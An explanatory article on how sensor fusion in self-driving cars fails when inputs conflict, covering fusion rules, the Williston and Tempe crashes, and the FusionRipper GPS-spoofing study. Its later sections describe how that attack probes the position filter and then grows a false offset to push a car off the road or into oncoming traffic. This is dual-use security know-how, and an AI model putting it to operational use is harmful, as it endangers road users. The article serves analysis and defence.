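# Attacks on multi-sensor perception: how systems that combine vision, sound and spatial sensing fail when their inputs conflict

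## How a machine combines its sensors, and what disagreement does to the result

A machine with multi-sensor perception uses several kinds of sensor at once to estimate its surroundings or its own position. A self-driving car typically carries cameras, radar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors, and many also carry LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Drones and household robots carry fewer sensors. Audio-visual language models, which take video and sound as well as text, have a similar task with recordings. Each kind of input is called a modality, and sensor fusion is the step that combines data from several sensors into one estimate.

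Engineers fuse sensors because every sensor has faults. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) distinguishes three benefits. Sensors can measure different things and fill each other's gaps (complementarity). They can measure the same thing, so that one covers when another drops out (redundancy). Or they can together yield a quantity that neither yields alone, as when adding an inertial sensor to a single camera makes it possible to recover scale (cooperation). The hope that fusion also protects against attackers rests almost entirely on redundancy, since an attacker who deceives the camera must still deal with the LiDAR. How much protection redundancy gives depends on the rule the system uses to resolve disagreements and on whether its sensors can fail together.

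### What each sensor measures and misses

A camera records the light arriving from each direction. Its image shows the colour and texture of objects, any writing on them and their precise direction, but a single image does not measure distance directly. The camera also depends on light from elsewhere, so darkness, glare and a dirty lens all degrade the image.

LiDAR emits pulses of light and times their return. The distance to a surface is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the pulse's round-trip time. A pulse returns from a car 30 m away after 200 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 15 cm. LiDAR produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points with accurate geometry but no colour. Distant objects get few points, and rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses.

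Radar sends out radio waves. Their echo gives an object's distance, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Radar works far better in darkness and bad weather than a camera or LiDAR, but its angular resolution is coarse, so it measures a car's distance much better than its direction. A camera has the opposite strengths, which is why the two are often paired.

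A microphone registers changes in air pressure. It can pick up a siren behind a building, where no camera can see it. It cannot detect a silent object, and echoes and noise make its signal harder to interpret. Finding a sound's direction requires several microphones and comparing when the sound reaches each one.

Two further sensors measure the machine's own position and motion. A satellite positioning receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Its position error does not keep growing over time, but tall buildings and foliage degrade the signals. An inertial unit needs no outside signal. It measures rotation and acceleration, and software adds these up over time, once to get velocity and again to get position. Small errors add up too, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth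 of gravity, makes the position wrong by 18 m after one minute. The unit therefore needs regular correction from another source, very often satellite positioning.

LiDAR, radar and satellite receivers all detect a signal of a known form and compute a distance or position from its timing. An attacker can therefore cause a false measurement by sending a false signal of the right form at the right moment, which is called spoofing.

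### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data. For a camera and a LiDAR this means finding the pixel that belongs to each LiDAR point, and the calculation has two steps. Let P be the point's position as the LiDAR measures it. A rotation R and a shift t convert it to the camera's point of view:

P′ = RP + t = (X, Y, Z),

where Z is the distance straight ahead of the camera. Then a division by Z gives the pixel:

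u = αX/Z + u₀, v = βY/Z + v₀.

Here α and β are the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the image centre. All these constants make up the calibration, which describes the camera's optics and the position and angle of one sensor relative to another. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at u₀ = 960, a point 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead appears at u = 1,060. The system can then give the point that pixel's colour, or store the point's distance in the pixel.

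Two properties of this calculation recur in many attacks. First, it is sensitive to angle. If R is wrong by one degree, every point in the example moves about 17 pixels sideways. At a distance of 50 m, that is nearly 0.9 m, enough to give a pedestrian's LiDAR points the colours of the wall behind. Second, dividing by Z discards distance, so a point 4 m to the right and 40 m ahead also lands at u = 1,060.

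Mid-level fusion first runs each sensor's data through its own neural network to produce features, which are lists of numbers that capture what the network has learned is useful in the data. The system then merges the features, commonly on a grid that represents the ground seen from above. LiDAR points can be placed directly in the grid's cells, but camera features need either a depth estimate or a learned mechanism that looks up the relevant parts of the image for each cell. A final network detects objects from the merged grid. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, find that most recent camera-radar models fuse at this level. Mid-level fusion is the most opaque choice when sensors conflict, because the trained weights, rather than an explicit rule in the code, determine what happens when camera and LiDAR features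 contradict each other. Only testing can reveal how the system will behave.

In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and the system then compares the resulting lists. The LiDAR detector produces a 3D box and the camera detector a flat one. The system projects the corners of the 3D box onto the image with the formula above, draws a rectangle around them, and computes its overlap with the camera's rectangle, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes a match as an overlap above some threshold. If two boxes 100 pixels square are offset sideways by 20 pixels, their overlap is 0.67. At 50 pixels it falls to 0.33, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would treat them as two different objects. *CLOCs* (2020), a late-fusion method for camera and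 LiDAR, also requires both detectors to assign the same category. The rationale is that a real object yields nearly identical boxes in both sensors, while false detections rarely coincide. This holds for accidental errors but does not account for an attacker who deliberately produces matching false detections. The comparison also ignores distance, because it takes place in the image and the projection discards that information.

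The boundaries between the stages are not sharp. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) places PointPainting, a method that labels LiDAR points with the output of an image-recognition network, between early and mid-level fusion. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes HydraFusion as switching among all three stages according to the driving scene, which helps in difficult conditions if the system judges the scene correctly. Late fusion is the easiest to reason about. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) says that it tolerates missing data but can produce inconsistent decisions. Both traits arise because the sensors' results stay separate until the end, so the system can lose one harmlessly but may also have to combine results that contradict each other.

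### Report if either detects it, or only if both do

Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each miss 1% of real objects and raise false alarms in 1% of empty places, and that their errors are independent. A system that reports an object if either detector finds one misses only the objects that both miss, which is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. It also passes on every false alarm from either detector, so it raises false alarms in 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of empty places. A system that requires both detectors to agree misses about 2% of real objects and raises false alarms in 0.01% of empty places.

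| Rule | Real objects missed | False alarms | To hide a real object, deceive | To create a phantom object, deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 0.01% | about 2% | both | one |
| Both detectors | about 2% | 0.01% | one | both |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | two | two |

A phantom object is one that the system reports although nothing is there. Under the "either" rule, an attacker can create one by fooling a single sensor, and the car will probably brake hard for no reason. Under the "both" rule, the easier attack is to hide a real obstacle. If one detector misses the obstacle, the system disregards the other's correct detection, and the car may drive into it.

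When a system combines two yes-or-no detectors, an attacker who fools the right sensor can always create a phantom object or hide a real one. If the system reports an object whenever the detectors disagree, one fooled sensor is enough to create a phantom, and if it reports no object, one is enough to hide something real. A rule that always follows the LiDAR allows both attacks to anyone who controls the LiDAR. Adding a third detector and taking a majority vote helps in theory, because either attack then requires fooling two detectors. Most real systems combine confidence scores instead of votes, but they have the same problem because a score must still cross a threshold before the car brakes.

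### Two positions, one estimate

Positions are numbers, so a system can average them. The usual method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation σ, which expresses how much the sensor's readings normally scatter. Gammelli and colleagues derive the result for two independent readings z₁ and z₂ with bell-shaped errors:

fused position = (z₁σ₂² + z₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

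fused variance = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Suppose one sensor measures the car's position as 0 m and another measures it as 2 m. If their standard deviations are 0.1 m and 1 m respectively, the more precise sensor gets 99% of the weight, and the fused position is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02 m. If both standard deviations are 1 m, the fused position is 1 m, which matches neither measurement.

The variance formula does not contain the readings z₁ and z₂, so a disagreement between them shifts the fused estimate without changing its stated uncertainty. If both sensors have a standard deviation of 1 m, the fused estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71 m whether the readings are identical, 2 m apart or 200 m apart. Practical systems therefore add an outlier test, which rejects a reading that is implausibly far from the expected one. A gap of 2 m would probably pass this test, because two such sensors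 working normally differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker would have to falsify the imprecise sensor's reading by 101 m to shift the first estimate by 1 m, and any outlier test should catch an error that large. Falsifying the precise sensor's reading by 1.01 m would have the same effect. Inverse-variance weighting is the best way to combine two independent sensors with known errors, but it gives the most weight to the sensor an attacker would most like to control. The weights also describe how well each sensor performs in normal operation, and a spoofed reading can have excellent stated precision even though it is false.

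### Redundancy needs independent failures

Both examples multiplied probabilities, or their continuous equivalent, which is valid only if an error by one sensor makes an error by the other no more or less likely. Small departures from this independence matter a great deal. Suppose the two detectors still miss 1% of objects each, but a tenth of each one's misses have a cause that blinds both, such as thick fog. The "either" rule then misses about 0.11% of objects instead of 0.01%.

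The damage is less visible in position estimates. If the errors of two equally good sensors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8 and σ = 1 m, the true standard deviation is 0.95 m, but the formula for independent sensors gives 0.71 m. Gammelli and colleagues warn of this overconfidence and list ordinary sources of shared error, including shared mountings, timing and maps, and weather that degrades cameras and LiDAR together. They recommend a more cautious formula, Covariance Intersection, when the correlation is unknown. For two equal sensors, its stated precision is no better than that of one sensor alone. This keeps the stated confidence from being too high but does not correct a falsified reading.

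An attacker can be a shared cause of failure in both sensors. The figure of 0.01% is the chance that two unrelated accidents coincide, so it doesn't apply when someone has prepared one deception for the camera and another for the LiDAR. If a single physical object deceives both sensors, the attack may succeed about as often as the less reliable of the two deceptions would alone.

Redundancy also covers only the properties that both sensors measure. Camera and LiDAR data can be checked against each other to confirm whether something solid is in the lane. But even in a car with three kinds of ranging sensor, only the camera can detect whether a traffic light is red.

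### Kinds of conflict and the aims of an attacker

Sensor readings can conflict in meaning, place or time. In a conflict of meaning, the camera's software labels a life-size picture of a person on the back of a bus as a pedestrian, while the LiDAR measures a flat panel. In a conflict of place, both sensors detect the same van, but their positions for it differ by 3 m, perhaps because a bent bracket has put the calibration out of date. In a conflict of time, each measurement is correct for the moment it was captured, but the system treats measurements from different moments as simultaneous. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a radar reading that arrives 30 milliseconds after the measurement. If the car ahead is closing at 30 m/s, using the arrival time misplaces the car by 0.9 m. This error looks just like a conflict of place in the data, but recalibrating the sensors would make it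 worse.

Attackers can take three approaches. The first is to make the sensors disagree. For instance, blinding one sensor can make the machine stop, or make it discard a real obstacle if it requires both sensors to detect one. The second is to make the sensors agree on a false object by presenting it to several of them at matching positions and times. This is harder, and it defeats any check that only tests whether the sensors agree. The third is to find out which sensor takes priority in a disagreement and fool that one, so that correct readings from the others have no effect.

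Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attack works without that knowledge, relying on the system's visible behaviour or on methods that worked against other models. A grey-box attack uses partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Many white-box attacks compute an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to the input, often small, chosen to make the model err. These labels don't cover everything an attacker needs to know about a fused system. Forging agreement between sensors requires at least a rough idea of their calibration and close control of timing, even if the attacker knows nothing about the neural network. Exploiting the rule for resolving conflicts requires the attacker to know or guess which sensor takes precedence.

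### How few studies attack the fusion

Khan and colleagues reviewed research on these attacks, narrowing 124 candidate papers to 48 peer-reviewed ones from 2019 to 2025. They coded each by sensor, point of attack and attacker knowledge. Forty-one of the 48 cover attacks that manipulate a sensor's input, and six cover attacks at the level of fusion (a paper can fall under more than one heading). Only seven cover attacks on a fused system, and the researchers identify three of those as working through a single sensor. Only a handful of papers therefore cover coordinated attacks on several sensors at once.

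Meanwhile, sixteen of the 48 papers propose a defence built on fusion, often, the review finds, without an experiment to show that the fusion would catch the attack in question. The review attributes the shortage of studies of attacks on fusion partly to the resources they require. Deceiving two sensors in step takes more equipment and more kinds of expertise than deceiving one, and ideally access to commercial fusion software, which manufacturers keep closed. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers that also covers robots and hearing, likewise lists the fragility of fused perception among the field's overlooked problems. With so few studies, little is known about how well fused systems resist attack, and the shortage does not by itself show that they are weak.

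Khan and colleagues try to supply some of the missing evidence with a simulated forgery. They pasted a pedestrian into a recorded street image, added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR recording, and ran a detector on the result. The detector gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They say that they edited recordings and did not test whether anyone could produce such signals on a road. A more serious problem is that the detector they call a fusion model is PointPillars, which their own background section lists among the algorithms that work on LiDAR data alone. If they used it in that form, the false points were enough to cause the detection and the pasted image played no part. To show that the detection depended on the two sensors agreeing, they would have to remove each half of the forgery in turn and see the false pedestrian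 disappear both times.

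## Road vehicles whose sensors disagreed with no attacker present

There are few studies of attacks on fused perception, but crash investigations offer another kind of evidence because investigators can recover what a system recorded on a public road. Two fatal crashes in the United States show how rules for combining sensor data perform in traffic, though fusion does not fully explain either crash.

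### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a trailer on a highway near Williston. The truck pulling the trailer had come from the opposite direction and was turning left across the Tesla's lanes. The Tesla was travelling at 74 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features that steers and holds a chosen speed but relies on the driver to watch the road.

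Two federal agencies investigated the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the causes of accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The car used one camera and one radar to detect objects far ahead, and a chip from the supplier Mobileye combined their data. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), automatic braking required both sensors to agree. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes the case closest to this crash. With cruise control on, the car could brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar also detected it.

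The records show no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds, no collision warning and no sign that the system identified the truck, so they do not establish that one sensor detected the trailer and the other prevented braking. They also contain very little raw data. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) explains that the car saved radar and camera snapshots only when a collision warning or emergency braking occurred. Neither occurred, so no snapshot exists, and the images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. The logs show that the system did not act on the trailer, but not whether the radar received an echo from it.

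Other accounts fill this gap with explanations that nobody can check against recorded data. Tesla said that its system did not notice the white trailer against a bright sky. A September 2016 news story, reproduced by Techyes, adds that the car mistook the trailer for an overhead road sign. If both explanations are right, the radar registered something that the software classified as harmless, and the camera registered nothing that would have corrected the mistake.

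NHTSA's explanation is better supported and does not require the sensors to have disagreed. Mobileye's chip classified vehicles by comparing them with a large collection of images of vehicles' rear ends, which the side of a trailer does not resemble. The radar's software looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was moving across its path. The two sensors work on different physical principles, but their designers had prepared both for rear-end collisions, so both could miss a crossing vehicle. On a test track, the Tesla and a comparable Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was meant for crossing traffic.

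Williston is therefore weak evidence of a fusion failure, but fairly strong evidence that failures in two different sensors may not be independent. Acting on a detection from either sensor would have helped only if one sensor's software had flagged the trailer as an obstacle, and nothing in the records indicates that it did. NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage for long periods. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) estimates that he had a clear view of the truck for about seven seconds.

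### What it costs to trust a single alarm

Tesla made the radar wait for the camera because many harmless objects look like obstacles to radar. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) quotes the company's examples of overhead signs where the road rises and bridges where the road dips underneath. From a distance, both appear to be directly in the car's path, and satellite positioning does not measure height accurately enough to show whether the car will pass under them. By the time the slope changes, it is too late to brake. Tesla also told Fortune (2016) that even the bottom of a soda can may look large and dangerous to radar.

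Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 20 such objects an hour and its radar misjudges one in a thousand. If the radar could brake alone, the car would brake unnecessarily once every 50 hours. If an emergency that only the radar detects occurs once every 5,000 hours, the driver experiences a hundred false stops for each useful one, and any of them could cause a rear-end collision. Concern about false braking also helps explain why the industry had not extended automatic braking to crossing traffic. A project that NHTSA sponsored before 2011 found that prototypes could not respond reliably to crossing traffic, and its report cited the difficulty of adding such braking without more false activations.

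Four months after Williston, Tesla announced that radar would become a primary sensor, able to trigger braking without the camera's confirmation. According to its post, which Electrek reprinted, radar had previously only supplemented the camera. The new software compared successive radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, to separate real objects from stray reflections. To avoid false braking for signs and bridges, Tesla used its customers' cars to record where the radar would have made them brake and whether the driver did. If several drivers passed an object safely, the company could add it to a map of places where cars would ignore the radar's alarm. Tesla said it would let radar trigger braking on its own only once the data showed that false braking would be rare.

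Musk, Tesla's chief executive, believed that the upgraded system would have braked for the trailer in Williston, but nobody can test that without the raw radar data. The map also has a weakness. When a truck stands under a listed sign, the map marks that spot as a source of false alarms, so the software must distinguish the truck's echo from the sign's. The upgrade did not end such crashes. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a Tesla that drove under a slow-moving trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 and also lost its roof.

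### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with a LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras, was driving itself while an operator supervised. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash in detail from the car's recordings, which was not possible for the Williston crash.

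| Seconds before impact | Category, and sensor that supplied it | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (LiDAR) | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating (LiDAR) | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | Stationary |
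| 2.5 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) needs about 42 m to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The car could have started braking three seconds after first detecting her and still stopped in time.

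The car did not stop because its software kept predicting the wrong path for Herzberg. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software treated her as stationary again after nearly every change. When a classification lasted long enough to build a track, the prediction was still wrong because the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assigned unknown objects no destination and treated them as stationary. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not provide for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

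At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. After the delay, braking within the permitted limit could not prevent the collision, and the system was not programmed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The impact occurred at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down towards where she kept her phone until about a second before it.

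The first two rows of the table give the strongest evidence of a fusion failure. The radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. When the LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object with no history and no known velocity. Uber's software gave some sensors' tracks priority over others and favoured recent detections, and in this handover it lost information it already had. Every recorded change of category after that came from the LiDAR, so the conflict was between successive interpretations of one sensor's data. The Tempe crash was mainly a failure of tracking and prediction, and the poor handover between sensors contributed to it. Uber later changed how the system fused sensor data and made it keep an object's history when the category changed. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as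 a contributing factor.

The report also describes a conflict between sensors that Uber had avoided by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which used a camera and a radar, whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the benefit.

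### Is it safer to have fewer sensors?

In August 2025 Musk defended removing sensors as a general principle. Uber's chief executive had said that a solid-state LiDAR now cost $500 and asked why a carmaker would leave it out. According to Teslarati, Musk replied that LiDAR and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention". In a post that Futurism quotes, he asked "which one wins?" if they disagree with the cameras.

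Tesla had already acted on this view. It began removing radar from its cars in May 2021, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y, and extended the change to the Model S and Model X in 2022 (Electrek, 2025). InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report that several engineers had warned Musk against it. The change left the cars relying on cameras alone, whereas in 2016 Tesla had allowed them to brake on radar data without confirmation from the camera.

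Musk's question is fair. A car needs cameras anyway, if only for traffic lights. Radar gives a coarser picture of where things are, and it can improve a decision only if the software lets its readings override the camera's or at least reduce confidence in them. If the software brakes on radar alone, the car stops for bridges, but if it also requires a camera detection, radar doesn't help when the camera misses an obstacle. Engineers could spend the time they put into rules for such cases on improving the camera software instead. As evidence, Musk says Tesla's safety improved once the company concentrated on vision.

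Removing the radar ends the disagreement but leaves the camera's error in place. If a camera misses a white trailer against a bright sky, a car without other sensors has no sign that anything is wrong. The software also doesn't have to choose between sensors at once, as the question "which one wins?" implies. It can slow the car moderately while it collects more data, or give the radar more weight in fog and the camera more in clear daylight. Such rules are hard to get right, as the Tempe timeline shows, but Uber responded there by repairing the tracking and keeping the sensors.

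Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, argues for combining sensors. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports the view of the company's engineering vice president that LiDAR and radar matter for safety "under all conditions". The usual reason is redundancy in darkness, glare and rain. In August 2026 Waymo's chief executive ruled out full autonomy with cameras alone, as TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports. The company also described gradually turning driver assistance into self-driving as a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads as aimed at Tesla. That criticism concerns the path of development as much as the choice of sensors.

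Waymo's main evidence is its service. 中财网's *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from September, reports that Waymo has more than 200 million miles of road data, about 4,000 taxis in 14 US cities and some 500,000 paid trips a week. It says Tesla is still testing while preparing to mass-produce the Cybercab, a camera-only taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. These figures show that a company can manage conflicts between sensors well enough to run a large driverless service, but not that cameras alone could never do the same. Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (November 2026) notes that most other manufacturers also combine several kinds of sensor, and that both approaches remain unreliable in unusual situations.

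### Why crash rates do not settle the dispute

In its inquiry into the Williston crash, NHTSA compared crashes per mile in Teslas before and after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, and found a drop of almost 40%. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim* disputes this figure, citing the agency's footnotes. Only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before the installation, so the two rates largely describe different groups of cars. The later miles also included driving with Autopilot off. Even a sound comparison would have measured the effect of software rather than sensors.

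Comparing Tesla with Waymo is even more confounded, because the two fleets differ in their software, the roads and hours they drive, and whether a human is supervising. Comparing Teslas from before and after the company removed radar would keep the manufacturer constant, but the cars would also differ in their software, which Tesla updates continually.

Severe crashes are also too rare for small differences to show. Suppose a fleet without radar has one severe crash per 100 million miles, and radar would prevent half of them. If each fleet drives 200 million miles, the expected number of severe crashes is two without radar and one with it. If crashes occur independently, the fleet with radar would still have at least as many as the fleet without it about 39% of the time.

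After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with automation switched on, in a standard format. This would make crash rates more reliable, but isolating the sensors' effect requires comparing cars that differ only in their sensors. A manufacturer could fit radar to a random half of otherwise identical cars and adapt the software only as far as the extra sensor requires. It could also replay recorded drives without the radar data and count the obstacles the software then misses. Replay is cheaper and safer, but it cannot fully predict what would have happened next, because a car that brakes earlier changes how nearby drivers respond.

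## False satellite signals that take over a fused position estimate

The crashes at Williston and Tempe were accidents, but an attacker can choose which sensor gives a false reading. Satellite positioning is an obvious target. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, and a receiver will follow a counterfeit that is stronger than the real signal. Researchers widely expected sensor fusion to limit this threat, because a self-driving car also locates itself with LiDAR and inertial sensors.

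*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examined that expectation using the positioning software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The fusion resisted false signals most of the time, but when it failed, the fused estimate followed the false signal and the software discarded the genuine LiDAR readings as errors.

Small position errors matter in such a car because it steers along a lane stored in a detailed map, on which it calculates its position to within centimetres. Its perception software detects only obstacles, not the edge of the road. If the position estimate drifts to the right, the car steers left to correct it and ends up too far left by about the same distance. Shen and colleagues calculate that a sideways error of 0.895 m takes a car off a local road, and that an error of 2.405 m puts it in the oncoming lane.

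### How the filter weighs a new reading

Apollo receives about 200 inertial readings a second, five LiDAR positions and one GPS position. The LiDAR positions come from matching each scan to a stored map. A Kalman filter combines all three. It keeps a running estimate x of the car's position and a variance P that expresses how uncertain the estimate is, and it alternates between two steps. In one dimension, the prediction step uses the inertial data to move the estimate forward:

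x ← x + distance moved, P ← P + Q.

Q is the process noise, the uncertainty that the movement adds. The update step then takes in a position reading z with variance R:

K = P / (P + R)

x ← x + K(z − x), P ← (1 − K)P.

K is the gain, the share of the disagreement that the filter adds to its prediction. The update is inverse-variance weighting again, with the filter's prediction as one of the two readings. Apollo does the same calculation with matrices because it also estimates velocity and orientation.

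Before each update, an outlier test compares the disagreement with what normal errors would produce:

χ² = (z − x)² / (P + R).

This is the chi-squared test. The usual threshold is 3.841, which a genuine reading with normally distributed errors exceeds 5% of the time. When a reading exceeds the threshold, the filter discards it or uses only part of it. P appears in both the gain and the test, so when the filter's position uncertainty is high, it accepts larger disagreements and also shifts its estimate further in response to them.

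### How an honest reading becomes the outlier

Suppose the car's true position and the filter's estimate are both 0 m. GPS and LiDAR readings each have a variance of 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 10 cm), and process noise is zero. A false GPS reading then gives the car's position as 0.5 m.

If the state variance P is also 0.01, the test value is 0.25/0.02 = 12.5, and the filter rejects the reading. If P is 0.09, the value is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and the filter accepts it. The gain is 0.9, so the estimate moves 0.45 m away from the true position, while its variance, the filter's measure of uncertainty, falls to 0.009. When the LiDAR then correctly reports 0 m, the test value is 0.45²/0.019, or about 10.7, so the filter rejects that reading. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. If the attacker keeps moving the false position outwards, the LiDAR readings stay too far from the estimate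 to correct it.

A smaller false offset has little lasting effect on the filter with low state variance. A false reading at 0.27 m would pass the test and move the estimate 13.5 cm, but the five correct LiDAR readings that arrive before the next GPS reading would reduce that shift to about 4 cm. In this simplified case, one false reading can pass the test and make the filter reject the LiDAR readings only if the state variance is more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times the measurement variance.

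### Why the attack waits

Shen and colleagues tested how often Apollo's filter is that vulnerable by simulating ten-second attacks on a four-minute recording of a real drive. For every false GPS reading, they tried offsets up to 10 m and kept the one that moved the estimate furthest. Even these best-case attacks moved it by less than 50 cm in 71% of the ten-second windows, and by less than the 0.895 m needed to leave the road in 76%. But in 14% of the windows the error exceeded 2 m. In all of these it grew exponentially and, according to the logs, the filter rejected LiDAR readings in the later part. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 cm.

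The odds of a take-over were about 21 times higher in windows that began with the filter already uncertain, and about 12 times higher in windows where the LiDAR software reported low confidence in its own positions. Both conditions arise from ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching, so an attacker cannot schedule them or detect them from outside the car.

The researchers' attack, FusionRipper, therefore starts by probing the filter, shifting the GPS position sideways by a small constant distance while the attacker follows the car and watches its place in the lane. Apollo's position error is normally about 5 cm. A drift of 30 cm, enough for the car to touch the line of a narrow lane, suggests that the filter has become uncertain and is accepting the false readings. The attack then increases the offset exponentially to match the growth seen in the vulnerable windows.

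The researchers also tried each stage alone, and random offsets, on the Apollo recording. Each attack could last up to two minutes.

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Across six recordings, the full attack succeeded from at least 97% of starting points when the goal was to force the vehicle off the road, and from at least 91.3% when the goal was to force it into the oncoming lane. Success rates can be this high even if the best attack fails in most short windows, because the attacker can wait for a vulnerable one. If 24% of ten-second windows are vulnerable, and each is independent of the others, a two-minute period has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Real windows are not independent, so this is only a rough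 check, but it suggests that waiting accounts for much of the attack's success.

### How far the success rates can be trusted

*FusionRipper* tested the attack by inserting false positions into recorded sensor data and running Apollo's filter on the result. The project page cites cost, safety and ethical problems as reasons for not attacking a real car. The researchers assumed that the counterfeit signal would appear as precise to the receiver as a typical real one. They also assumed that the attacker follows in a car with similar sensors and can track the victim to within centimetres, but they did not test this on a road.

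Shen and colleagues simulated imperfect spoofing. Random position errors with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm barely changed the results on the Apollo recording, and errors three times as large lowered the success rates to 84.3% and 74.2%. But Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, that real satellite spoofing is often precise only to within metres. They also regard the need to spoof continuously as this attack's main bottleneck. Errors of a metre are far outside the range Shen and colleagues tested, and would be about as large as the offsets the probing stage relies on.

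The headline rates also use the best attack settings for each recording, which were chosen afterwards and were different for all six. In a fairer trial, the researchers chose settings using four recordings and tested them on a fifth, rotating through five recordings. The average success rate was then 84.2% for making the car leave the road and 80.7% for making it enter the oncoming lane. An attacker who can rehearse on cars of the same model could expect results closer to these.

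Another weakness of the same five recordings is that they came from a public dataset without the map that Apollo's LiDAR positioning needs. The researchers instead supplied LiDAR positions that were always correct and had typical confidence. They argue that this makes the attack harder, which is plausible because poor LiDAR confidence was one of the main conditions for a take-over. But the synthetic drive also used perfect LiDAR positions, and ten-second attacks there achieved almost nothing. The filter's uncertainty on the five recordings presumably came from noise in the real GPS and inertial data, or from small mismatches between those data and the substituted positions. Such mismatches would make part of the attack's success an artefact of the test.

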